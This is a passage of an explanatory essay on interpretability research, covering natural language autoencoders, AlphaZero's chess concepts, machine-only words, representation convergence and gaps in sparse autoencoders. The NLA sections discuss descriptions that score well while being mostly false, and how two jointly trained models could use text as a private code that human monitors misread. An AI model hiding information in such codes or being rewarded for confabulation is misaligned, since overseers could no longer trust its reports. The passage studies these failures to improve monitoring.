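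They then told Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, in a way that would be hard to remove. One description compared the items in an unfinished list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". Carthage still appeared in 9% of the NLA's descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. At the end there were two mentions in 1,000 descriptions, one of them about Carthage College, and neither was admiring.

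This is good news for NLAs, since an opinion that Claude slipped into the summaries would probably not survive training if it were unrelated to the activations. But training removed the Carthage material because it was useless, regardless of whether it was true. The descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every passage doesn't help the reconstructor determine which activations to produce. A false statement can be useful if it varies with the passage.

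### Deliberately false descriptions

In the main experiment, Zhang and Turner told Claude to identify the important features of each passage, then state related nonsense that was "100% false". One passage advertised a workshop on Latin American arpilleras (textile pictures). Claude wrote that arpilleras came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages, and that the final word, "wheat", ended a digression about Japanese pottery.

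Zhang and Turner ran both trained NLAs on 1,000 new passages. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and scored each claim for truth, with partial credit.

| Starting descriptions | FVE after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA first trained on false descriptions became slightly more truthful with further training, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The normal NLA became less truthful.

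For a passage on exercise machines that broke off in the middle of the word "exercise", the normal NLA described marketing for rehabilitation exercise, which was partly right. The NLA trained on false descriptions described a book, which was wrong. Both correctly reported that the text ended with "exer".

Even when told to state only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the final word of the passage correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token mattered far more for reconstruction than the rest of the description. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only that paragraph of the normal descriptions, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. So the false descriptions may have worked largely because of this one true detail. If so, the experiment shows that an NLA can score well when most of its text is false, but not that the score came from the false parts.

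In another quick experiment, the verbalizer started by trying to quote the last 64 tokens of the passage, which it did badly. After training, the NLA again had an FVE of 0.67, but its text was now a loose imitation of the passage. For a passage about a television network and a dishonest web developer, it wrote a new paragraph about finding a reliable web developer.

Zhang and Turner acknowledge several limits. They used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents where Anthropic had used 100,000, and a language model judged the claims. They call claims "implausible" instead of "false" because they could check them only against the passage. If the passage is a bread recipe, a claim about dogs is very unlikely to describe the network's activations correctly, but nobody knows what those activations represent. Their normal NLA also produced much less truthful descriptions than Anthropic's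 NLA for Opus 4.6, so starting with false descriptions might have a different effect on a larger model.

### Why rebuilding does not fix the meaning

The loss depends only on the activations that come out of the reconstructor, so the words in between can mean anything the two models have learned to treat consistently. Suppose that σ is a rule that replaces every possible description with a different one and never uses the same replacement twice. A new verbalizer writes σ(*z*) wherever the old one wrote *z*, and a new reconstructor reverses the replacement before it reads. Then

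*AR*′(σ(*z*)) = *AR*(*z*)

The rebuilt activations, the loss and the FVE are all the same. If σ swaps "dogs" and "baking", the new pair will describe a passage about greyhounds as being about baking and still produce the right activations. The text then works as a code whose plain reading is wrong. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compares this to the signalling games of the philosopher David Lewis, in which a signal means whatever the sender and receiver have agreed on.

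The scores for feature labels at least depend on a simulator that was not trained with the explainer. An NLA's two models are trained together, and the training does not reward either for using words as people do. Ventris's Etruscan reading had a similar weakness, because he matched good sound values to the wrong meanings. An NLA could also transmit a pattern that has no human name using any phrase that the verbalizer applied to it consistently, and a high FVE would not show that the phrase was a substitute.

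Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the information probably wasn't hidden in the exact wording or the order of the points. But these tests can't rule out a code that uses the ordinary meanings of the words. "This passage is about baking" means the same thing in French, so a reconstructor that had learned to map baking to greyhounds could still do so after translation.

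The rhyme experiment is better evidence on this point. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description changed the poem in the way an English reader would expect, so for that NLA the word "mouse" had something close to its usual meaning. This is probably largely because the starting summaries were mostly sensible.

### Do the false details carry information?

A post titled *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* tests this directly on another Qwen model. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the NLA's descriptions had no support in the passage. Replacing these details with others of the same kind, such as Redmond with Austin, lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and styles lowered it by only 0.072. The reconstructor seems to depend heavily on the details, even though most of them are false. But the replaced details may have included correct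 quotations of the last word, which could explain part of the drop.

Lek and colleagues checked the claims made by four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They found that 92.6% of the claims from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA were unsupported or contradicted, as were about 76% of those from the NLAs for the two largest models. The 92.6% figure is almost the same as Zhang and Turner's for their normal NLA, although the judge was a different model and the released NLA was not trained on Zhang and Turner's smaller dataset. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three models, the text generally became less truthful and less well written as reconstruction improved.

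But the same text was useful to a model that had not been trained with the verbalizer. Given only the description from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, that model picked the passage's true continuation from ten candidates 98% of the time. A private code could not have helped an outside reader this much. Some of the success probably came from the last word, which strongly hints at what follows, and some from false details that still indicated the right subject. For example, a reader could infer from an invented Korean chronicle that the passage concerned Korean history.

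For 40 conversations, Denamganaï checked whether the reconstructor produced activations closer to the real ones from the NLA's own description than from descriptions of other conversations. It did in all 320 comparisons. He then had another model change a single claim in each description, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, where guessing would give 50%.

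Denamganaï concludes that NLA text identifies the activations but barely distinguishes true accounts from false ones. The second conclusion is less certain than it looks, because he assumed that the original descriptions were true. The NLA was built on Qwen2.5-7B, for which Lek and colleagues found most claims unsupported. If the passage mentioned neither trademarks nor copyright, neither version of the description was true, so comparing them could not test whether the reconstructor does better with true text. The sample of 35 was also small.

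### Rewarding true statements

Lek and colleagues show with a simple example that a true description can earn no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. "Horizontal" is true of right and left and rules out up and down, but the reconstructor still has to give one answer. If it guesses "right", the squared error is 0 for right and 4 for left, an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

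Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activations as well as the description. The noisy copy might leave "right" and "up" equally likely, in which case the description "horizontal" would be enough to identify "right". The share of unsupported or contradicted claims was lower than with ordinary NLAs they trained on the same models, falling from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. The descriptions were about as useful as those from ordinary NLAs for predicting facts about the passage. However, most claims were still unsupported, and the new objective doesn't measure whether claims are true either.

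Researchers can also reward truth directly. The post on Qwen adds a score for the share of names and numbers in the description that appear in the passage. Over 800 more training steps, that share rose from 12% to 42%, and the FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. So the NLA could be much more truthful without reconstructing activations any worse, but the original objective didn't reward truthfulness.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model to reward true claims and penalize false ones. When they did this throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges, so they limited it to the last 50 steps. The claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss of performance on most other tests.

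They also found the clearest sign that NLA text can contain information a reader would not get from the passage alone. Qwen3-8B usually identified a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the passage itself. But the score for historical period peaked early in training and then fell while reconstruction kept improving, so the NLA with the highest FVE was not the best one for identifying the period.

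These rewards work because a judge can compare a claim with the passage. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring each claim to be true of the activations themselves. The passage does not show whether a claim such as "the model suspects a test" is true, and a judge that rewarded whatever sounded reasonable would favor familiar human explanations.

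## Chess concepts in AlphaZero that had no human name

A judge that rewards an NLA for true claims has to compare them with a text it can interpret. Chess allows another kind of test, because a concept that helps someone find better moves is useful even if nobody can name it. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games, and plays better than any person. Two overlapping teams have searched its activations, first for human chess concepts from a list and later for concepts absent from human games.

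### Human concepts without human games

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and estimates who will win and which moves are promising. A search procedure then uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied the network alone. Researchers had already found human concepts in networks for images and text, but those networks, unlike AlphaZero, could have acquired the concepts from human-made training data.

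McGrath and colleagues treated a concept as a formula that turns a position into a number. They took many formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written them to measure ideas such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They added 116 concepts of their own, some as simple as whether a player still has both bishops. They calculated each concept's value for positions from 100,000 human games and trained linear probes to predict these values from AlphaZero's activations, layer by layer and at many points in training.

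Many probes did badly on the untrained network and began to improve quickly around step 32,000 of the million training steps. By step 64,000, a probe on the tenth layer accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. A second training run gave similar results. Probes for random labels failed in every layer, so the successful ones had not simply memorized their answers.

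In the longer preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) also used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Material, the value of the pieces each side has, began to matter at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the authors, provided a separate check. Before seeing these results, he studied 100 games from each of three pairings between earlier and later versions of the network:

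| Training steps | How Kramnik thought the later version was better |
|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | It had a solid grasp of material |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | It understood king safety better in unbalanced positions |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | It judged better which attacks would succeed |

The first two rows roughly match the order in which the concepts became useful for predicting AlphaZero's estimates, but Kramnik, too, could describe the games only with human concepts.

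The probes missed some concepts on the list, many of them about pawns. The probes themselves may have been at fault, since training pushed each one to use only a few of a layer's 16,384 activations. Many probes also stopped improving after about the tenth of the network's 20 layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either choose moves or compute features that were not on their list, but probes for listed concepts can't distinguish between these explanations.

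The probes' mistakes were more informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. In all 12 where the probe favored White much more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search will follow them up, but AlphaZero's network evidently takes some of them into account. The pattern of errors therefore showed how the network's evaluation differed from the human-defined score, and the difference was easy to describe in ordinary chess terms.

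### Directions missing from human games

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) criticize interpretability research for trying to "shoehorn" machine knowledge into existing human knowledge. They wanted to find the concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't already have. They ran positions from grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, and counted how many independent directions each set of activations covered. AlphaZero's games covered fewer directions than the grandmasters' games at the input but more in two late layers, so the researchers searched those layers for new concepts.

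They had no labels to train a probe on, so they used AlphaZero's search instead. For a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and some worse alternatives. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept might explain the preference, and looked for a direction *v* along which the preferred line scores at least as high at every step:

minimize |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

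Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations at step *t* in the preferred line and in a worse one. Minimizing the sum favors directions that use few neurons. A direction of all zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so a useful solution also needs some minimum difference between the lines. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

Here is an invented example with three neurons:

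| | Preferred line | Worse line |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (3, 5, 1) | (2, 2, 4) |
| Step 2 | (2, 6, 5) | (4, 1, 3) |

After step 1, any of the three neurons could explain the preference, because the first two are higher in the preferred line and the third is lower. Step 2 rules out the first and the third, which leaves the direction (0, 1, 0). Schut and colleagues narrowed the choice further by comparing the preferred line with several worse ones that branch off at different moves.

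This procedure can return a meaningless direction, so the researchers filtered the results. They first tested whether each direction was teachable by training another AI agent on positions that exemplified it, and kept the direction if the agent got better at playing such positions. They then tested for novelty, keeping only directions that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. For example, suppose that activations from human games vary only in the first two of three neurons, while those from AlphaZero's games vary in all three. A concept with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is then mostly new, because the directions in human games can reproduce only the 0.6 component.

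Schut and colleagues used the directions that passed both filters to make chess puzzles with solutions. In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack with a rook capture, but AlphaZero moves the queen away to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. The regrouping takes a long time and gives Black a chance to improve its position, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels tend to oversimplify.

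### Four grandmasters

The researchers therefore taught the concepts through examples. Four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title, first tried to solve positions that exemplified the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions and took another test. All four found more of the moves that AlphaZero would have played in the second test than in the first. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

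Schut and colleagues call this a preliminary study, and four participants are too few to show how large the effect is. Because the score measures agreement with AlphaZero, someone who noticed that the answers tended to be surprising could improve without learning any particular concept. Teaching a second group from AlphaZero positions chosen at random would help separate these explanations.

The results suggest that researchers can find a useful concept in activations and teach it without labeling it. They don't show that AlphaZero has concepts that people can't learn, because only concepts that people could learn would have improved the grandmasters' scores. The first filter has a similar bias because it discards every direction that the other agent failed to learn from those examples, though some of those directions may not be noise.

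Schut and colleagues also count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as "superhuman knowledge." They say that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. The queen move therefore looks more like a good idea that nobody had named than the product of an alien concept.

The novelty filter provides good evidence that a direction is unusual in human play, but this does not quite show that the concept is unknown to humans. The filter compares AlphaZero's games with human games, using activations from AlphaZero's network for both. If the network uses a concept no human has when evaluating ordinary human positions, that concept will be active in the human games too, and the filter may reject it as familiar. Conversely, a direction could be missing from human games because grandmasters know the idea but avoid the positions where it matters.

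### The argument for new words

Been Kim, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, drew a much broader conclusion with two colleagues at Google DeepMind. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that humans and machines have different concepts, and that people need new words to discuss the machines' concepts and to explain their own to machines. OpenAI had already warned that some neurons might represent concepts people have no words for. Hewitt and colleagues go further and expect even the concepts that humans and machines seem to share to differ on closer inspection.

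They give the example of a neuron that OpenAI found in 2017, which tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it a "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume that it matches human sentiment. A new name such as "sentimentₘ", with *m* for "machine", would remind them to look for differences. A made-up name for the coffee feature in Llama would also have helped, because nobody would have assumed that the feature stood for coffee.

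Readers learn nothing from a made-up name until someone has worked out how to use it. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They say that a successful new word has to be within reach of what the learner already knows, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. The chess study had the same restriction, and world champions were chosen for it because such strong players seemed most likely to learn the concepts.

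Hewitt and colleagues concede that people may be able to describe anything by combining existing words, but argue that long descriptions are cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what they meant every time, and could not form words like "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't support the claim in their title that we can't understand AI using our existing vocabulary, since a concept that needs a long description can still be understood. In Othello-GPT, the ordinary words "mine" and "yours" were enough once researchers tried them.

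### A word for brevity that people would not recognize

In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught new words to Gemma 3, a small open model from Google. For each word, they added a token to the model's vocabulary and adjusted only the list of numbers that represents it. To teach a word for single-sentence answers, for example, they added "Give me a … answer" to ordinary questions, with the new word in the gap. Training made one-sentence answers more likely and the model's usual long answers less likely.

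They then asked Gemma what the word meant. The training examples had contained no definitions, but the model could often describe the word anyway. To check a description, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how far the answers changed:

score = (result − usual behavior) / (training examples − usual behavior)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples 1.2. A prompt that brings the average down to 15.8 therefore closes 27.1/41.7 of the gap, or 65%. These are the scores for five of the seven concepts they tested:

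| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |

The 15.8 comes from an informal trial. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of its word for single-sentence answers, the list included "lack". They then asked for "a lack answer", and the answers became much shorter. The same request reduced the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because models treat them as equivalent but people would not. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer also made Gemma more flattering, but closed only 25% of the gap.

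Some of these synonyms may describe the starting word used in training as much as the concept. Training has to start from the numbers for an existing word, and the researchers used "accurate" for the three concepts about length and "single" for the other four. Gemma's synonyms for its short-answer word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Its synonyms for frequent use of "like" included "solitary" and "lone", which had almost no effect on its answers. "Lack" is harder to explain this way, and it worked in a second model, but the researchers relied on their own judgment that people would not connect it with brevity.

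A description can also score well without being good. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, and to include misspellings. It produced answers that scored about 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, higher than the 7.6 for the training examples, but a string of random characters is a different kind of wrong answer from a mistaken fact.

If "lack" does mean brevity to several models, a label could mislead people even without the kind of private code that an NLA's two models might develop. An explainer might use a word in a sense that other models act on but no human reader would guess, and the label could then score well when the score is based on another model's predictions.

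Most of the concepts in this experiment were human ones that the researchers had chosen in advance. The closest to a machine concept was "likely", which meant that Gemini would assign the answer a higher probability than a reference answer. People can easily define this concept in a sentence, but they can't reliably recognize such answers by reading them. Gemma produced a suitable answer 67% of the time with the learned word, and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. So a new word can help a model use a concept that people can define but not apply, although it doesn't teach people to apply it.

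### Do networks converge on human concepts?

The case for new words depends on machines having different concepts from humans, and two hypotheses cast doubt on this. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed, holds that the world favors certain concepts. For example, the temperature of a room affects things outside it, but the exact positions of the gas molecules in the room make almost no difference to them. Any human or machine that learns to predict the room's effects should therefore arrive at something like temperature.

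Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that as models become more capable, they converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design or training data, or if one processes images and another text. In support, researchers found that more capable models tended to have more similar representations.

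One way to measure similarity is to compare neighbors. Give one network photographs and another network their captions. For each item, find the *k* items with the most similar activations in each network, and calculate

overlap = (number of shared neighbors) / *k*

If a robin's three nearest neighbors are a sparrow, a finch and an apple in one network and a sparrow, a finch and an eagle in the other, the overlap is 2/3. The score for the two networks is the average overlap across all items. Other measures compare the overall arrangement of the activations.

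*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise their similarity scores. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues recalculated the score many times with the items shuffled, so that a photo of a robin might be paired with the caption for a tractor. If correct pairs score 0.40 and shuffled pairs score 0.35, most of the apparent agreement is unrelated to the content. After this correction, the convergence on measures of overall arrangement largely disappeared. Networks still agreed on which items were neighbors, even between images and text, but not on how far apart those neighbors were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are close to one another.

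Other researchers have questioned how to interpret what is left. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that the surviving measures differ from the others both in being local and in comparing neighbors' identities rather than distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the reported link between performance and similarity depends on the neighbor measure, and that researchers have not agreed on what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

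*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a philosophical difficulty called the disjunction problem. If an animal's brain state occurs both when it sees a horse and when it sees a cow on a dark night, we can't tell from the correlation alone whether the state means "horse" and is sometimes mistaken, or means "horse or cow in the dark". Similarity scores also rest on correlations, so they can't settle what two networks represent, even if the networks agree. The paper suggests looking at how a network uses a representation in a task.

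These comparisons are also between networks, and two networks could share a concept that no human has. If both learned from photographs and captions that people made, their agreement might partly reflect what people choose to photograph and how they describe it.

AlphaZero avoids the second problem, which makes the probing results better evidence for convergence on human concepts, but it converged only in some respects. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and compared the replies it preferred in a common opening called the Ruy Lopez. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly preferred a different one. Chess theory considers the two replies about equally good. By contrast, the value of a queen follows from the rules, and the network's estimates of piece values approached the conventional ones. This roughly fits the natural abstraction hypothesis,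 which would predict more agreement where the game favors one answer.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that the gap may narrow while machines approach human ability but should widen again once they pass it. AlphaZero shows a hint of this. As AlphaZero became stronger, Stockfish's threat score became easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations, then harder. Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. The network may have learned a different concept of a threat, or it may have stored the same concept in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

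## How an alien representation would be missed or misnamed

None of the cases so far, including AlphaZero, has produced a confirmed alien representation. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the methods could easily have missed one. Suppose, for example, that a language model uses a pattern people have no word for, and that researchers follow the usual steps of collecting texts, training an SAE, having an explainer model label its features, and scoring the labels.

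### Where the pattern could drop out

Researchers can find the pattern only if it occurs in the texts they collect. If it occurs in one passage in ten million and they collect a million passages, there is about a 90% chance that none of them contains it. An SAE trained on passages without the pattern can't learn it. An SAE trained on other texts might have a feature for it, but the feature would look dead because it wouldn't activate on any of the collected passages.

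Even when the pattern occurs often enough, the SAE may not learn a feature for it. If it does, the explainer may write a vague description that predicts the activations badly, and researchers who want labels they can trust will then discard the feature. Anyone who kept only the GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 labels scored at least 0.8 would have discarded more than 99% of them. Many of the discarded neurons probably do something ordinary that GPT-4 described badly, so a low score is little help in finding the alien ones.

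### What sparse autoencoders leave out

An SAE never rebuilds the activations exactly. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the part that SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 failed to reconstruct. Weighted sums of the activations predicted about half of this error and 70–95% of the variation in its size from one token to the next, so the error is not purely random noise. Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same passages as smaller ones.

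The researchers called the unpredictable remainder nonlinear error and trained new SAEs on each part separately. The nonlinear part was harder to reconstruct, and the features its SAE learned were harder to interpret. Both parts affected the model's predictions in proportion to their size. With the number of active features fixed, enlarging the dictionary barely changed the size of the nonlinear part in the middle layers, so a larger dictionary may never capture it.

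The nonlinear error could come from an alien representation that was not a direction, or from a systematic fault in the SAE. Engels and colleagues removed some of this error using features from earlier layers' SAEs, which suggests that at least that part did not come from an alien representation.

The usual measure of an SAE's quality can hide how much is missing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines models in which a single direction accounts for much of the variation in the activations. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of the error lies in the other directions:

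share unexplained in the other directions ≈ total share unexplained / (1 − *w*)

If the dominant direction accounts for 99% of the variation and an SAE leaves 0.2% of the total unexplained, it leaves about 20% of the variation outside that direction unexplained. In Qwen2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33.0% of the variation outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models in the study, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

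An SAE can also reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their artificial test with 3,200 equally common features, one type of SAE accounted for about 67% of the variation but recovered only three of the features. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) notes, citing earlier work, that two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries. A pattern might therefore have a feature in one dictionary and none in the other.

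These gaps mean an alien representation could easily be missed, but they are not evidence of one, because a rare, ordinary concept would be missed in the same way.

### Days of the week in a circle

A pattern may also escape an SAE because no single direction can represent it. In an earlier study, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, an open language model, arrange the days of the week in a circle. With the days numbered *k* = 0 to 6, the position of each one is roughly

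(cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7))

Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, so it takes two numbers to identify a day. Because training penalizes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for having many active features, it tends to learn several features that each cover part of the circle, instead of two that work together. Someone who read the examples for one of these features would see a day's name and have no reason to suspect a circle. Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping features with similar directions into clusters and plotting the activations that each cluster reconstructed.

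Researchers also showed that the circle of weekdays has a function in Mistral. They gave the model prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the starting day to another point on the circle. Doing this in the early layers changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the day token's activations. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it solved only 8 of 49 such problems, so the shape alone doesn't show that a network can calculate with it.

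Engels and colleagues automatically scored 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by how hard each was to break into simpler parts. The clusters for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, which leaves 25 others in the top 28. The researchers say they don't know whether they failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters or whether there was little more to find. A shape built from an alien concept would not be as easy to recognize as a calendar.

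People can also recognize a shape but misname part of it. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" moved the activations towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved them towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar shifts in Llama 3.1. But clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts about as large as those from clock times.

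Gupta and colleagues then had the model predict the hour at which a train would leave. Steering along the circle, halfway to the next or previous day, changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. Steering equally far in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. If so, "late on Monday" was a human label for a gap between two states.

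### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives a list of tokens without character counts. It has to keep track of the number of characters since the last break, subtract that number from the line width, and compare the result with the length of the next word.

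The average activations for different character counts form a twisting curve that needs about six dimensions. Ten features divide up the curve, each firing over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65. But a single direction accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count, so a researcher who stopped there could easily have concluded that the model stores the count along a line.

The researchers first probed for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the position in the line and the line width, because they didn't yet know that the model represented the two separately. Learned dictionary features gave them a better starting point, but reading the passages that activated those features left them confused. Dozens of features seemed vaguely connected with line breaks, and the differences became clear only when the researchers tested them on synthetic text, such as prose rewrapped at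 widths from 15 to 150 characters.

To check the result, the researchers removed the six dimensions from an early layer. This had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. They could also change whether the model broke the line by swapping in the average activations for a different count.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar features in open models, including one in Llama 3.1 that is most active about 62 characters into a line. The automatic labels for these features often sounded plausible but didn't mention that they track position. T-Tech could see this role after plotting each feature's average activation against the character count.

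Features that track the number of characters since the last line break aren't alien, because ordinary English can describe what they represent. But they are the closest known example of how an alien feature might look to a labeler, because readers don't notice the count, and two passages that are both 62 characters into a line may have nothing else in common. The researchers could guess this variable and calculate it for every token, but nobody would know what to calculate for a truly alien representation.

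### Twenty weddings

Suppose that a feature represents the imagined pattern and that the explainer receives the passages that activate it most strongly. To use invented numbers, the feature is active in 1,000 of a million passages, and 300 of those 1,000 are about weddings.

| Rank by activation | Passages | About weddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 20 | 20 (100%) |
| 21–200 | 180 | 130 (72%) |
| 201–1,000 | 800 | 150 (19%) |
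| All | 1,000 | 300 (30%) |

The explainer reads the top 20 passages and writes "references to weddings". This label accurately describes those passages but leaves out 70% of the passages that activate the feature.

OpenAI's way of scoring labels would rarely expose the mistake. Suppose another 100 passages about weddings don't activate the feature, so the label is wrong for 800 passages in a million. The chance that the five random passages in the test include any of those 800 is about 0.4%.

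Choosing the examples at random from the 1,000 activating passages would help. The chance that five of them are all about weddings is about 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so five random examples would almost always show that the label is wrong, even though the 20 strongest examples support it. But the reader would then typically have one or two passages about weddings and three or four that seem unrelated to weddings or to one another. She would probably call the feature polysemantic or leave it without a label. The representation would then be missed rather than misnamed, which is still an improvement because people have more reason to look again at an unlabeled feature than at one with a plausible label.

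A larger dictionary could make the pattern harder to find. The SAE might learn one feature for the 300 wedding passages and several others for the remaining 700. The label "weddings" would then be correct, but no feature would correspond to the original pattern.

### From concept to feature and back

Researchers can search for a feature that matches a concept, as Klotz and colleagues did, or for a concept that matches a neuron, as in Network Dissection. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain why the two searches can produce different matches. They treat a concept as the set of inputs it covers, and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it.

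Suppose a feature fires on all 100 tokens that begin with *b* and on 150 others whose second letter is *b*. If no other feature fires on most of those 100, anyone who searches for a "begins with *b*" feature will find this one. But that label describes only 40% of the tokens that activate it.

For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the narrowest feature in Gemma 2 that fired on 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Across 36 SAEs, the tokens that activated the feature were roughly the ones beginning with the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for *b*, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". The SAEs seem to have learned something closer to "this letter near the start", which nobody would have put on a list of concepts.

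In the researchers' tests on artificial data, the mismatch was worst for concepts whose features also covered the whole of another concept. When they took the features chosen for such a concept and looked for the label that fit them best, they got a different concept at least 80% of the time. This happened less than 5% of the time for concepts covered by another concept's features.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the inputs that activate two features at once. In one pair, one feature responded to forms of "add" and the other to verbs about sorting. Both activated on "add", "insert" and "delete", which share a meaning that neither feature had alone. A rule described 31% of such overlaps well, and the researchers could find no meaning in some of the others. If a network used an overlap like this as a unit, a list of labels for single features would omit it.

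If a neuron's concept is defined as the set of inputs that activate it, even a neuron that looks polysemantic has one concept of its own, and it is a mixture only relative to human vocabulary. This is a useful correction, but the definition also gives concepts to neurons in a random network. It therefore can't separate an alien concept from noise without evidence of what the network does with that concept.

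### Five checks on a label

In the earlier cases, researchers caught wrong or forced readings with five kinds of check:

| Check | Example | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen evidence | Greek sound values tried on the tripod tablet | A label that fits only the examples it came from | A mistake on inputs that the new evidence also lacks |
| Rival labels | "Mine" tried against "black" in Othello-GPT | A label that fits worse than another | A wrong label, if nobody thinks of a better one |
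| Controls without meaning | Labels for networks with random weights | A score or effect that would appear anyway | Which label is right, if the effect is real |
| Intervention | Suppressing the feature labeled "references to coffee" | A feature with a different effect from the one the label implies | A wrong label that implies the same effect |
| Answering "none of these" | No close relative for Iberian | A match that the method forced | Whether the pattern is alien, missing from the list or noise |

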